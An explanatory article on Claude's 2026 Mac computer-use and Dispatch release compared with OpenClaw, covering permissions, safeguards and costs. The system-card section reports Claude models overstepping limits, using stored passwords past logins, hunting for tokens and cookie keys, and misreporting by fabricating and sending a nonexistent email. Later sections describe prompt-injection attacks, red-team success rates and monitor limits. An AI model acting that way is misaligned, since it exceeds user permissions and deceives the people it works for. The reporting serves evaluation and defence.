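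On the same day, Anthropic extended Dispatch to Claude Code, so a programmer could start a coding session from a phone. Anthropic suggested having Claude prepare a morning briefing during a train ride, change and test code, or keep a 3D printing project on schedule. The printing project probably depends most on Claude using the screen, since 3D printer software often has no connector.

According to The Decoder, part of the technology came from Vercept, the start-up Anthropic had bought in February. Kiana Ehsani, one of Vercept's founders, wrote that her team shipped its first product less than four weeks after joining. It is unclear how much of the finished feature came from Vercept.

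### Connector, browser, then screen

Claude's first choice is a connector, followed by the Chrome extension and then the screen. In Claude Code, Claude also considers a typed command before it opens a browser.

The order runs from the most exact information to the least. A connector returns the text of a message or the details of an appointment. The Chrome extension lets Claude read a page's contents as well as see the page, while controlling the screen gives Claude only a picture to work from.

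Anthropic partly enforces this order through limits on what Claude may do in each kind of program. The limits in the September 2026 version of the guide, some of which may be newer than the launch, apply when Claude is controlling the screen:

| Kind of program | What Claude can do |
|---|---|
| Browsers and trading platforms | Look |
| Terminals and programming editors | Look, click and scroll |
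| Everything else | Look, click, scroll, drag and type |

Claude therefore can't fill in a web form by moving the mouse around a browser window. It has to use the extension, which has its own permissions for each website. It also can't type a command into a terminal window, because that would bypass the controls on its ordinary commands.

When Claude uses the screen, it repeats the same cycle of screenshots and clicks as in the 2024 beta, but Anthropic now supplies the surrounding program, which shrinks the screenshots automatically. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, where a screenshot of 3,456 by 2,234 pixels is reduced to about 1,372 by 887 before Claude receives it. If something is too small for Claude to read, Anthropic advises enlarging it in its app rather than changing the display's resolution.

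### The pitch deck, step by step

In Anthropic's demonstration, a person running late asks Claude to export a pitch deck as a PDF and attach it to the meeting invitation. This task involves several programs and could use all three methods. If the deck were in Keynote, Apple's presentation program, and the invitation were in Google Calendar, the task would go roughly like this.

1. The user writes the request on the phone, and Dispatch passes it to the Mac. If the Mac is asleep, the task cannot start.
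2. Claude looks up the meeting through the Google Calendar connector, which the user authorized when setting it up. If two meetings have similar names, Claude may pick the wrong one.
3. Claude looks for the deck. It can search any folder the user has shared with Cowork. If the folder holds both a draft and a final version, Claude has to guess or ask.
4. Claude has no connector that can export from Keynote, so it asks for permission to use the program. The request goes to the user's phone. A user who is already talking to a client may not see it, and the task waits.
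5. With permission, Claude opens Keynote's menus, chooses the PDF export and saves the file. It may click the wrong item, but the next screenshot gives it a chance to notice.
6. Claude attaches the PDF through the calendar connector if the connector allows attachments. If not, it opens the calendar in Chrome, where it may need permission for the site. With a calendar program that had neither a connector nor a web page, it would ask for access to that program and click through it.
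7. Claude reports on the phone that it has finished.

Sending the wrong deck would be worse than a stalled task, because the other people at the meeting might open it before the user noticed. The permission requests might not prevent this, since approving Keynote only lets Claude use the program and doesn't confirm that it has chosen the right file. The user could lower the risk by giving Claude the file's exact name when assigning the task.

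### The virtual machine and the real desktop

After this release, a single Cowork task could run partly in the virtual machine and partly on the user's Mac. Scripts that Claude writes still run in the virtual machine, but Claude's clicks happen on the Mac itself. If the deck were a PowerPoint file, Claude might convert it with a script in the virtual machine, but to export it from Keynote, Claude has to operate the user's own copy of Keynote.

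It is therefore wrong to describe all of Cowork as sandboxed. On 17 March, MacStories accurately described Dispatch as a way to control a "sandboxed Cowork session", but that description was no longer accurate after 23 March. VentureBeat made the distinction clearly at the launch.

Not all of Cowork's other protections apply to computer use either. Anthropic requires Cowork to get the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. But in its general guide to Cowork, Anthropic warns that computer use works "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". If a user has approved Finder, the Mac's file manager, Claude might therefore empty the trash without asking again.

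### Permission for each app

Claude asks before it uses a program for the first time in a session, and the user can allow or deny it. According to the September guide, the approval lasts until the session ends. In coding sessions that Dispatch starts, it lasts 30 minutes, which limits how long an approval stays open while the user is away. The request includes an extra warning for programs that would give Claude unusually wide access. For a terminal, the warning is "equivalent to shell access", and for Finder, it is that Claude can read or write any file.

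This stops Claude from using programs unrelated to the task. While Claude works, it also hides the windows of programs the user has not approved, so that a private chat open in the background doesn't appear in a screenshot.

The permission does little to limit what Claude can do inside an approved program. A user who lets Claude into their mail program to find one message has also let it delete and send messages. An approved program can also open one the user never approved. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may open in Chrome. Anthropic says it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the page from loading. Loading the page is enough for some attacks, because the address can carry stolen data to the attacker's server.

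Frequent requests would also bring back the approval fatigue that Cowork's virtual machine was meant to reduce. Asking once per program interrupts users less than asking about every click, but it leaves more to Claude's judgment.

### Blocked apps

At launch, Anthropic blocked investment platforms and cryptocurrency tools by default, and users could add other programs to the block list. The list is one of the firmest safeguards because the harness enforces it independently of the model. Claude cannot open a blocked program even if instructions in a malicious email lead it to try.

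Anthropic advises people not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps, but the only examples it gives of apps it blocks are investment and cryptocurrency apps, so users are safer blocking the others themselves. Claude can also affect a blocked program indirectly. For example, if someone blocks Mail but approves a word processor, Claude might be able to open a draft in Mail with the word processor's Share button, though it could not then press Send.

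### Training against risky actions

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring money, trading shares, deleting or changing files, typing in sensitive data and collecting pictures of faces. Training can cover cases that a list of programs would miss, such as a payment button inside an otherwise harmless app. But training only makes these actions less likely, and Anthropic tells users that these limits "aren't absolute".

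Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the testing report published with the model, describes screen tasks that had no proper solution. The testers had left an improper one within easy reach, such as stored passwords that would get Claude past a login page, to see whether it would report the problem or work around it without asking. Sonnet 4.6 worked around it substantially more often than earlier models. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, it occasionally wrote one with made-up contents and sent it.

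An instruction discouraging such behavior easily reduced it in Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, the same approach did not work when that model was operating a screen.

Early versions of Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly when Anthropic's staff tried them in Claude Code. When asked to fetch some Slack messages, the model searched the computer for stored login tokens and for a key to decrypt the browser's cookies. Anthropic found no aim other than completing the task. A virtual machine limits this kind of initiative because it doesn't contain the user's cookies, but Claude can find more on the real desktop.

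### Scanning for prompt injection

Anthropic said its system would "automatically scan activations within the model" for signs of prompt injection. Activations are the numbers a language model computes as it processes text and images to produce its next word. They contain information about what the model is doing and, to some extent, which instructions it is following.

The announcement does not explain the method, but researchers had already worked on the idea. *Are you still on track!?* (2024) compared a model's activations before and after it read outside material, and used the difference to detect whether the model had drifted from its user's request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox. Before the model reads the email, its activations reflect only the request for a summary. If the hidden order then influences the model's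 task, the activations shift, and a small program trained on many such cases can recognize the shift.

Such a scan takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. It may also catch an attack whose harmless-looking wording would get past a filter that reads only the text. But the small program learns from examples and can miss an attack unlike any of them. It also doesn't help with Claude's own mistakes, such as the invented email, because they involve no attack.

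Detecting an attack also doesn't necessarily block it. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's safeguards mainly detect likely injections and alert the model, which takes the warning into account. The outcome therefore still depends partly on the model that the attacker is trying to fool.

### The stop control

The user can interrupt Claude at any time. In Claude Code, a notification appears when Claude takes over the screen, and pressing the Escape key stops the current action and brings back the hidden windows. Anthropic made sure that only the stop control receives the key press, because an attacker could otherwise try to make Claude press Escape to close a warning box.

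The stop control helps only if the user is watching, and Dispatch is meant to let the user be somewhere else. Pressing Escape also can't undo what Claude has already done. If Claude has sent one email and opened the next, Escape can keep only the second from being sent. In February, Summer Yue had to run to her Mac mini to stop OpenClaw, which shows how much an agent can do before its owner reaches the keyboard.

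### How often prompt injection worked

Anthropic measured Claude's resistance to on-screen prompt injection with Shade, an attack program made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks based on which ones work. This makes it a harder test than a fixed list of known tricks, which a model can learn to resist while remaining vulnerable to new ones. When Opus 4.5, an earlier model, reasoned at length before acting, none of the attacks from an older version of Shade succeeded, so Gray Swan built a stronger attacker.

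The table shows results for the two models subscribers were most likely to be using in March. The one-attempt figures are the percentage of single attacks that succeeded. The 200-attempt figures are the percentage of the attacker's goals for which at least one attempt succeeded. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before responding.

| Model | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 1 attempt, safeguards | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 200 attempts, safeguards |
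|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 12.0 | 8.0 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6, standard | 14.4 | 8.6 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 17.8 | 9.7 | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Opus 4.6, standard | 20.0 | 10.0 | 85.7 | 64.3 |

In one row, the success rate is higher with the safeguards (50.0%) than without them (42.9%), probably by chance. All the percentages for 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 goals. If so, the two rates differ by a single goal. The safeguards have a more consistent effect on single attempts, where they cut the success rate by about a third to a half.

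The figures also suggest that Claude was more vulnerable to some attack goals than others. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success whatever the goal, 200 attempts would achieve practically all of the goals. Shade achieved half, so its attempts must have almost always failed on some goals and succeeded easily on others. Users therefore can't infer much about the risk of a particular task from the 8% average.

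Anthropic wrote that success rates in real use "would likely be lower". The test used a simplified setting in which Claude always came across the malicious text, and Shade had been tuned against Claude. A real attacker first has to get the text onto the victim's screen and usually can't watch the result and try again 200 times. This is fair, but the test still shows that the safeguards could not be relied on against a determined attacker.

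The results in the browser were much better. Anthropic put malicious text into web pages in 389 scenarios and gave an attacker ten attempts at each. A program checked whether each attack had worked. With the safeguards in use by the time of the Sonnet 4.6 release, at least one attempt succeeded in two scenarios (0.51%) against Sonnet 4.6 and three (0.77%) against Opus 4.6. With an older set of safeguards, attacks had succeeded in only one scenario against Opus 4.6. Anthropic preferred the newer set partly because it raised one fifteenth as many false alarms in real use. People want to turn off a scan that keeps interrupting legitimate work.

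The browser and screen tests used different attackers and different numbers of attempts, so the gap between their results exaggerates the difference in safety by an unknown amount. The gap is still a second reason for Claude to try the browser before the screen. Anthropic later reported no successful attacks on its Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but that result does not cover other programs on the screen.

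### The MacStories test

In the most detailed early test, John Voorhees of MacStories tried 13 tasks from his iPhone, using Dispatch with files and connectors only. He concluded that it was "about a 50/50 shot whether what you try will work". MacStories published his *Hands-On with Claude Dispatch for Cowork* on the day Dispatch launched, six days before Claude could control the screen, though VentureBeat presented it as a first test of computer use.

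| Task | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a screenshot containing certain words | Files | Worked |
| Find screenshots of Apple's Shortcuts app | Files | Partly: found images with "shortcuts" in the file name |
| Show the first screenshot again later | Files | Worked |
| Summarize the latest note in Notion, a note-taking service | Connector | Worked |
| List the notes saved in Notion that day | Connector | Worked |
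| Add a web address to Notion | Connector | Worked |
| Summarize the latest email | Connector | Worked |
| List unfinished tasks in Todoist, a to-do app | Connector | Failed: authorization error |
| Open the Shortcuts app | Another Mac program | Failed |
| Send a screenshot by iMessage | Another Mac program | Failed |
| List the open Terminal sessions | Another Mac program | Failed |
| Show a food order open in the Safari browser | Another Mac program | Failed |
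| Get the address of the open Safari page with a script | Another Mac program | Failed |

Six of the 13 tasks worked and one partly worked, all among the eight that involved files or connectors. The five that involved another program on the Mac all failed, as one would expect of an agent confined to a virtual machine. Claude had itself suggested the script for the Safari address, so its suggestions did not always account for what it could not reach.

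The overall rate therefore depends mostly on which tasks Voorhees chose. It would have been much higher if he had tested only notes and email, and zero if he had tested only tasks that required Claude to operate programs. The test is good evidence of what Dispatch lacked on 17 March. Anthropic added screen control for tasks like opening an app or reading a Safari page, but the test does not show how well it handles them.

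Voorhees also found Dispatch slow. He sent several requests before he realized that Claude was already working on all of them. He thought Dispatch was not good enough to rely on away from a desk, but called it "a step in the right direction".

A writer for Fortune (2026) was happier with Dispatch after using it for a month. It helped the writer prepare for a meeting when lunch ran late, and it found a lost file on the desktop computer. Both tasks mainly involved finding information, the kind of task that had also worked for Voorhees.

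### Quotas and missing records

Some users complained that the new features used too much of their allowance. VentureBeat reported that one user, who paid $200 a month for the largest Max plan, wrote that Dispatch was "eating my quota like crazy" and had used 10% of it on a single prompt. This was one person's experience with an unknown task, but Anthropic had warned subscribers that Cowork would use more of their allowance than chat.

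Screen control makes the problem worse. Suppose a task takes 30 screenshots of 1,500 tokens each, or 45,000 tokens in all. If the harness kept every screenshot and the model processed them again at each step, the total would be 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or almost 700,000 tokens. Anthropic can reduce this processing by storing the model's earlier computations for reuse and by dropping old screenshots.

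Companies also complained that Anthropic's audit logs, which let an employer see what staff have done with Claude, did not include Cowork. Cowork kept its conversation history on the user's own computer, so if an employee's agent altered a customer's records, the company would have no central account of it. Anthropic advised against using Cowork for work subject to certain health, financial and government rules.

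One user pointed out a further difficulty with screen control. Claude uses its owner's mouse, keyboard and accounts, so other programs' records would not show whether Claude or the owner had made a change. VentureBeat thought the gap could be a "dealbreaker" for regulated industries. The question was not yet pressing for screen control in March, because Anthropic had left the feature out of its subscription plans for companies. The more immediate risk was that an employee would use a personal subscription on a work computer, where the employer's settings for Claude would not apply.

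## The two products compared as they stood in late March 2026

In the last week of March 2026, a Mac owner who wanted an agent could subscribe to Claude from $20 a month, or install OpenClaw for free and pay for a model separately. In the table, "Claude" means Cowork and Claude Code with computer use turned on. The OpenClaw column describes the settings of a new installation, most of which the owner could change.

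| | Claude | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Desktop app, one setting and two macOS permissions | Two typed commands, then a setup wizard |
| Operating systems | macOS for screen control; Cowork also on Windows | macOS, Linux, and Windows through a Linux layer |
| Choice of model | Anthropic's only | Any, including Claude or a free model at home |
| Interface | Claude's desktop and phone apps; chat apps for Claude Code | WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage and other chat apps; web page |
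| Usual way of acting | Connectors and scripts, then the browser, then the screen | Commands and scripts, then the browser; screen control is an add-on |
| Who can start a task | The user or a schedule; in Claude Code, also approved senders and programs | The owner, approved senders, a schedule, the heartbeat or a new email |
| Memory | Details from earlier jobs and one continuous Dispatch conversation | Text files that the agent writes and the owner can edit |
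| Extensions | Connectors, skills and plugins | Skills and plugins, many by strangers |
| Default permissions | Asks before using each new app | Runs commands without asking |
| Isolation | Virtual machine for Cowork's scripts, none for screen control | None unless the owner sets up a sandbox |
| Where data goes | To Anthropic | To the supplier of the chosen model, or nowhere with a model at home |
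| Price | $20, $100 or $200 a month, with usage limits | Free program, plus the cost of the model |
| Who answers for faults | Anthropic maintains the product; the user chooses the apps and supervises | The owner, with help from volunteers |

### Permissions, data and responsibility

The Information's *Claude is Gaining on OpenClaw* called installing Claude "relatively painless" compared with OpenClaw. An OpenClaw user first needed Node.js, the software that runs it. The user then typed one command to install OpenClaw and another to start a wizard for setting up the gateway, chat apps and skills. The OpenClaw README from early 2026 recommended this route on all three operating systems. These steps would be routine for a programmer but unfamiliar to many of Cowork's intended users.

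The two products differed most in their default permissions. In May, OpenClaw's developers described running commands without approval as the normal setting for an agent with one trusted owner, and called it "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user's experience. Summer Yue's deleted emails suggest that OpenClaw worked much the same way in February. This default lets the agent keep working while its owner is asleep, instead of stopping to ask about every command. Owners could require approval or allow only certain commands, but they had to know that these settings existed.

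Many owners left OpenClaw's sandbox off because it restricted what the agent could do. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a guide from April, a Docker sandbox had no network connection by default. A command inside it couldn't fetch email or install a program until the owner changed the setting. Owners could also run their own conversations directly on the computer and keep group chats in the sandbox.

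OpenClaw gave everyone in a group the same powers. If five colleagues could message one agent, each could direct it to use any file or account it could reach. The developers recommended separate agents for people who did not trust one another.

Running OpenClaw at home did not make its data safe. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that OpenClaw stored login tokens and API keys in unencrypted files, so a malicious program that could read those files could take over the accounts. Claude subscribers had fewer credentials to protect because they had no API keys to store.

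People who ran OpenClaw had little recourse when it failed. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, lists the program under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and change the code but excludes any warranty. OpenClaw's developers fixed flaws in the code, but by May their list of what were "not vulnerabilities by design" included prompt injection that did not also bypass another protection. If a hidden instruction in an email led an agent to delete files it was allowed to delete, they would not normally treat this as a bug. Anthropic treated reducing prompt injection as its responsibility, though it did not promise that its safeguards would work.

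### A morning briefing in both products

Fortune suggested using Dispatch for a daily summary of the calendar, unread email and Slack mentions. OpenClaw's users already had such briefings. Both products could produce this summary without controlling the screen, so a harder version of the task makes a better comparison.

Suppose the owner of a small wholesale business wants a message at 7 a.m. with the day's appointments, the emails that need an answer, and the number of boxes of one product left in stock. The owner's email and calendar are with Google. The stock figure is in an old Mac program that has no connector and accepts no commands. Both agents run on the same Mac and use Claude Opus 4.6.

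With Claude, the task would go roughly like this:

1. The owner connects Gmail and Google Calendar, turns on computer use and schedules the task in Cowork.
2. At seven the task starts, provided that the Mac is awake and the Claude app is open.
3. Claude fetches the emails and appointments through the connectors, which the owner has already authorized.
4. Claude asks for permission to use the stock program. An approval lasts for one session, so if each morning's run counts as a new session, the owner will get this request every day.
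5. Once the owner agrees, Claude looks up the product in the stock program and reads the number from the screen.
6. Claude writes the summary, which the owner can read on the phone.

With OpenClaw:

1. The owner installs the program, connects a chat app and a model, gives the agent access to the Google account and schedules the job. For the stock program, the owner also installs Peekaboo and grants it the macOS permissions to see and operate the screen.
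2. At seven the gateway starts the job. The Mac has to be on, but no chat window has to be open.
3. The model requests commands that fetch the emails and appointments, and OpenClaw runs them without asking.
4. The model may next look for the file in which the stock program keeps its data. If the file is in a common format, a short script can read the number directly.
5. If that fails, the agent captures the program's window with Peekaboo and works through its labeled buttons. An old program may not report its buttons to macOS, and then there are no labels to use.
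6. The gateway sends the summary to WhatsApp.

The first two parts of the briefing would take about as long in either product. For the stock figure, OpenClaw could be much faster if it found a readable file. Cowork could also try to read the file with a script, but only if the owner had shared the folder. Claude has the advantage when there is no such file, because it can work from a picture of the screen without an extra program.

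Claude's permission request is also the most likely thing to disrupt the briefing. If the owner doesn't answer it at seven, the summary is delayed or arrives without the stock figure. OpenClaw would run the command without waiting, even if it was badly written. A script meant to read the stock file could damage it, and by default OpenClaw would not check first.

Both agents read the inbox while nobody is watching, so the same malicious email could reach either one. An email that misled OpenClaw's model could get it to run any command the owner could run. In Cowork, a misleading email could make Claude misuse the connectors, the shared folders and the stock program, but Claude's scripts would stay in the virtual machine. Choosing Opus 4.6 for OpenClaw helps, because that model resisted attacks better than most other models in the experiments by Shan and colleagues.

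The stock figure would be the weakest part of either briefing. *Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark for always-on assistants, has 150 tasks that need only commands and 50 that also need a graphical interface. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, solved 40.0% of the first group and 7.3% of the second. The graphical interface may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups contain different tasks. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, fell only from 24.0% to 18.0%, so the benchmark's screen tools may also have been a poor fit for Claude.

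### What a month would cost

The price of an OpenClaw agent depends on how many tokens it uses. Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MacAgentBench*, measured this on 676 Mac tasks, such as organizing email or editing a Keynote presentation. With Opus 4.6, OpenClaw used an average of 263,000 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens per task. At Anthropic's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that comes to:

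- input: 263,000 × $5 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.32
- output: 1,200 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.03

The total of $1.35 matches the cost that Fu and colleagues reported. Almost all of it is input.

Heartbeat runs add to the cost of keeping an agent on all day. In the same study, two small models failed on OpenClaw after a single step and used about 8,000 input tokens, which is a rough estimate of the input for a run that does nothing. If such a run also produces 100 output tokens, it costs $0.0425 with Opus 4.6. At 48 runs a day for 30 days, the heartbeat costs $61.20 a month, not counting any work the agent does.

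The next table adds tasks of average size and GPT-5.4, which cost $0.40 per task in the study. That figure is consistent with prices of $2.50 and $15 per million tokens.

| Use | Opus 4.6, per month | GPT-5.4, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat only | $61 | $31 |
| Heartbeat and one task a day | $102 | $43 |
| Heartbeat and five tasks a day | $264 | $91 |

Claude Pro cost $20 a month, or $17 a month if paid yearly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*. At the token prices above, $20 would buy just under 15 average tasks with Opus 4.6, so a daily morning briefing of that size would use up the $20 in two weeks.

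The estimate could be too low or too high. A heartbeat run in a long conversation sends far more than 8,000 tokens. With 50,000, the heartbeat alone would cost about $360 a month in input. The Hugging Face researcher spent over $400 in a week, more than six times the weekly cost of the five-task agent. Owners could lower the cost by running the heartbeat less often, using a cheaper model for routine checks, or paying a reduced rate for text that the supplier had already processed and stored.

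Anthropic did not state the subscription's usage limits as a fixed number of tokens, so the table cannot show whether Pro or even Max would cover five such tasks a day. Part of OpenClaw's extra cost paid for its heartbeat, which Cowork did not have by default. For someone who wanted to use Claude for a few tasks a day, the subscription was very probably cheaper.

Some people had both because they ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription. OpenClaw's README "strongly" recommended a $100 or $200 Max plan with Opus 4.6, for the model's handling of long conversations and its resistance to prompt injection. On a Claude subscription, the heartbeat ran once an hour by default instead of every half hour, according to OpenClaw's April documentation. The five-task agent would still use about $233 worth of tokens a month at the public price. If it stayed within the limits of a $100 plan, the owner would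 save more than half. The dispute over this practice reached a critical point in April.

### The best case for each

Claude suited people who wanted the work done without running a server. HotHardware thought it might be the better option for anyone looking for "something that will just work". Subscribers got the model, harness, phone app and updates from one company for a known monthly price. Claude's defaults also protected people who never opened the settings.

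Permission requests were less of a burden for programmers by then. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6* describes Claude Code's new "auto mode", in which a separate program checks each command and asks the user only about those that seem risky. This is a compromise between asking about everything and OpenClaw's default of asking about nothing, though it depends on the checker recognizing risky commands.

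OpenClaw's strongest advantage was that its owner did not depend on one company. An owner who disliked a price rise could switch models, as the table above shows, and keep the same memory files, skills and chat history. An owner with private records could run a model at home, an option Claude's subscribers did not have. Programmers could read OpenClaw's code to see what the agent did with their data, and could change the code. Unlike Cowork, OpenClaw could also run around the clock on a rented Linux server.

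Anthropic's release caused no immediate collapse in demand for OpenClaw. According to The Information, OpenClaw had more than 400,000 downloads on 24 March, the day after the release, close to its record of 500,000 earlier that month. These counts can include automatic installations and updates, so they do not give the number of users.

### Tests on the same tasks

There appears to be no controlled test of Cowork's screen control and OpenClaw on the same tasks. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason. Olieslagers and colleagues work at Wajo AI, which makes an assistant called Fo, and wanted to compare it with its commercial rivals. Those products run only inside their makers' services and offer no way for another program to give them tasks and grade the results, so the team used OpenClaw, which anyone can install.

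OpenClaw, as installed, completed 42% of the simulated errands in Wajo's test, such as buying something with a discount code that appears only at checkout. Fo, Wajo's own agent, completed 71%. Three models with the same tools as Fo and one sentence of instructions completed between 50% and 64%. The gap between OpenClaw and Fo partly reflects how Wajo set up the test, since Wajo built Fo and OpenClaw had fewer tools. The results also don't show whether Claude's product would have done better.

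In May, Claude for Operators' *Cowork vs OpenClaw*, an informal comparison for business users, reported trying both products on common tasks and finding neither "categorically better". That impression is reasonable, but readers can't check it because the guide doesn't list the tasks or results.

An agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its model, so it was unsafe for HotHardware to guess that Claude would work just as well as OpenClaw because OpenClaw usually ran on Claude anyway. Fu and colleagues tested the same model, Opus 4.6, in different harnesses. With only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard, it completed 39.2% of the tasks and took an average of 27.1 steps. In OpenClaw, which also gave it commands, scripts and skills, it completed 73.7% and took an average of 8.6 steps.

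Much of that advantage came from the skills. On tasks that an OpenClaw skill covered, the scores were 55.9% by screen and 89.4% in OpenClaw. Without a matching skill, they were 16.2% and 45.6%, and a third harness with no skills scored slightly higher than OpenClaw, at 48.8%. The advantage also depended on the model, as GPT-5.4 scored 58.4% by screen alone and 60.7% in OpenClaw.

The 39.2% score comes from Fu and colleagues' own screen-only harness and should not be read as Cowork's score, because Cowork also has connectors, scripts and skills. The study supports Anthropic's decision to use the screen as a last resort, and it suggests that an agent limited to clicking would have done much worse than OpenClaw.

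The closest thing to a direct comparison involved Claude Code. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested several harnesses, including OpenClaw and Claude Code, on 60 long tasks, with four models in each harness. The tasks included sorting research papers, arranging meetings by email and clipping the goals from a video of a football match.

| Model | OpenClaw score (%) | Claude Code score (%) | OpenClaw time (minutes) | Claude Code time (minutes) |
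|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| GLM 5 | 42.6 | 31.0 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2 | 29.9 | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8 | 32.0 | 9.2 | 10.1 |

OpenClaw scored higher and finished sooner than Claude Code with all four models. Claude Code more often ran out of time before it had produced anything to grade. Neither was consistently cheaper. But none of the models was Claude, and Anthropic builds Claude Code for its own models, so a subscriber would never have used these combinations. The tasks also ran through the command line, so they did not test the computer-use feature Anthropic released in March.

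These studies don't show which product would finish more of a typical owner's tasks, make fewer harmful mistakes, or cost less for the same work. A fair test would run both on one Mac with the same Claude model and the same accounts, and include some tasks that need the screen. It would also need a person, or a program standing in for one, to answer Claude's permission requests after a realistic delay. If the tester approved everything at once, Claude would look faster than it would be for an owner answering from a train. If nobody answered, Claude would fail tasks it could do.

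## Was the release an answer to OpenClaw?

Several outlets presented the Mac release as Anthropic's reply to OpenClaw, but none quoted anyone at Anthropic on why the company built the feature or released it that week. In *You Can Now Let Claude Take Over Your Computer*, published in Entrepreneur magazine, Small (2026) called the release "Anthropic's answer to AI agents like OpenClaw" and gave no source. MacRumors supported its comparison by describing OpenClaw as a local program that takes messages through WhatsApp and Telegram and uses skills to manage files and automate a browser. That description leaves out screen control, the new part of Anthropic's release.

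VentureBeat made the strongest claim, that Anthropic's timing was "not accidental". It argued that OpenClaw had proved people wanted agents that act on their computers and would tolerate flaws in them. Nvidia had entered the market a week earlier, and so had small companies such as Coasty, which sells a desktop agent for Mac and Windows. This reading of the market is reasonable, but it is the reporter's own. The only Anthropic employee named in the article, the spokesman Ryan Donegan, talked about how easy the feature was to set up.

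VentureBeat also wrote that Anthropic was entering a market "that the open-source community essentially created". That is fair for agents that stay on all day and answer messages, but wrong for screen control, which Anthropic had offered to developers since 2024.

Coverage of Anthropic's earlier March releases relied on the same kind of inference. Natural20 titled its newsletter about Dispatch *Anthropic's OpenClaw clone*, but the text said only that the two were "pretty similar". Techzine's *Anthropic builds OpenClaw rival* said Channels gave Claude Code the approach that had made OpenClaw popular. DevOps.com's *Anthropic extends Claude Code into messaging apps, challenging OpenClaw's lead* called Channels "clearly" a move to keep pace with OpenClaw. The Information was more careful, listing the features Claude now shared with OpenClaw without saying why Anthropic had added them.

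"Answer" can also mean that customers could now choose one product instead of the other, and in that sense the outlets were right. One person quoted by VentureBeat welcomed the release on behalf of "non-tech folks who don't want or know how to set up OpenClaw".

Anthropic said in its launch post that it released the feature unfinished to learn where it worked and where it fell short. It did not say in the post why it built the feature or why it chose March.

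### Which product had each feature first

| Feature | OpenClaw | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from a phone to an agent on the user's own computer | 25 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 (Remote Control) |
| Messages through an outside chat app | 25 November 2025 | 19 March 2026 (Channels) |
| Tasks that start on a schedule | 28 November 2025 (heartbeat), 27 December (scheduled jobs) | 24 November 2025 (Chrome extension), 25 February 2026 (Cowork) |
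| Memory between conversations | By 12 January 2026 | Autumn 2025 (Claude's chat app) |
| Skills | 21 December 2025 | October 2025 |
| Screen control for developers | – | 22 October 2024 |
| Screen control for ordinary users on their own desktop | By 31 January 2026, as an add-on | 23 March 2026 |

OpenClaw's clearest lead was in messaging, since it could answer a WhatsApp message three months before Anthropic released Remote Control for Claude Code. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, called control of a personal device from a phone one of OpenClaw's big selling points and found Anthropic's version "a little bit janky". But programmers could already send prompts to Claude Code through web and phone apps. Remote Control used the same apps and added a connection to the programmer's own machine.

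Whether Anthropic or OpenClaw offered scheduling first depends on whether browser tasks count. Anthropic's Chrome extension gained recurring browser tasks four days before OpenClaw gained its heartbeat, but Cowork's schedules, which cover a much wider range of work, came 60 days after OpenClaw's scheduled jobs. In a post, Willison called scheduling the other "killer feature" of programs like OpenClaw and complained that Claude Code still lacked it. He updated the post because Anthropic had announced schedules for Cowork that day.

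Cowork and OpenClaw stored memory in much the same way. "Memory is just text files," Felix Rieseberg, who leads engineering for Cowork, said in an April interview on The MAD Podcast (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*). He said the model is told to write down anything that may matter later. OpenClaw had worked like this since January. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because language models read and write text, and a text file is the simplest place to keep their notes. Claude Code also read a file of standing instructions before OpenClaw existed.

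If there was any borrowing with skills, OpenClaw borrowed from Anthropic. Rieseberg told Latent Space that the idea for skills came from an internal prototype that needed figures from Anthropic's data warehouse. The team wrote a text file explaining where the data was and how Claude could request it, instead of building a special tool. This worked so well that they tried it for other tasks. Anthropic published skills in October 2025, about two months before OpenClaw could use them.

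Anthropic was also more than a year ahead in teaching a model to work a screen, but OpenClaw's users could try screen control on their own desktops before Anthropic's could. They needed an add-on, Peekaboo, which was in use before the January documentation that describes it. KrauseFx's *OpenClaw my automation setup* reproduces a WhatsApp chat in which Steinberger's agent lists its new abilities, including "Vision (Peekaboo + Cameras)". The chat calls the agent Clawdis, which suggests a date in December. The list covers seeing the screen but doesn't show that the agent could already click on it.

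In February the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy began calling programs like OpenClaw "Claws", and Willison defined the term. A Claw generally runs on personal hardware, communicates through messaging apps, acts on direct instructions and schedules tasks. Screen control is not part of that definition. By this standard, Anthropic came closer to OpenClaw with Cowork's schedules, Dispatch and Channels than with the Mac screen-control feature that headlines compared to it.

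### Rieseberg on sharing a person's computer

Latent Space published its interview with Rieseberg on 17 March, six days before the Mac release. The interview took place after 25 February, since one of the hosts mentions Cowork's scheduled tasks as already released. Rieseberg was therefore speaking less than four weeks before the Mac release.

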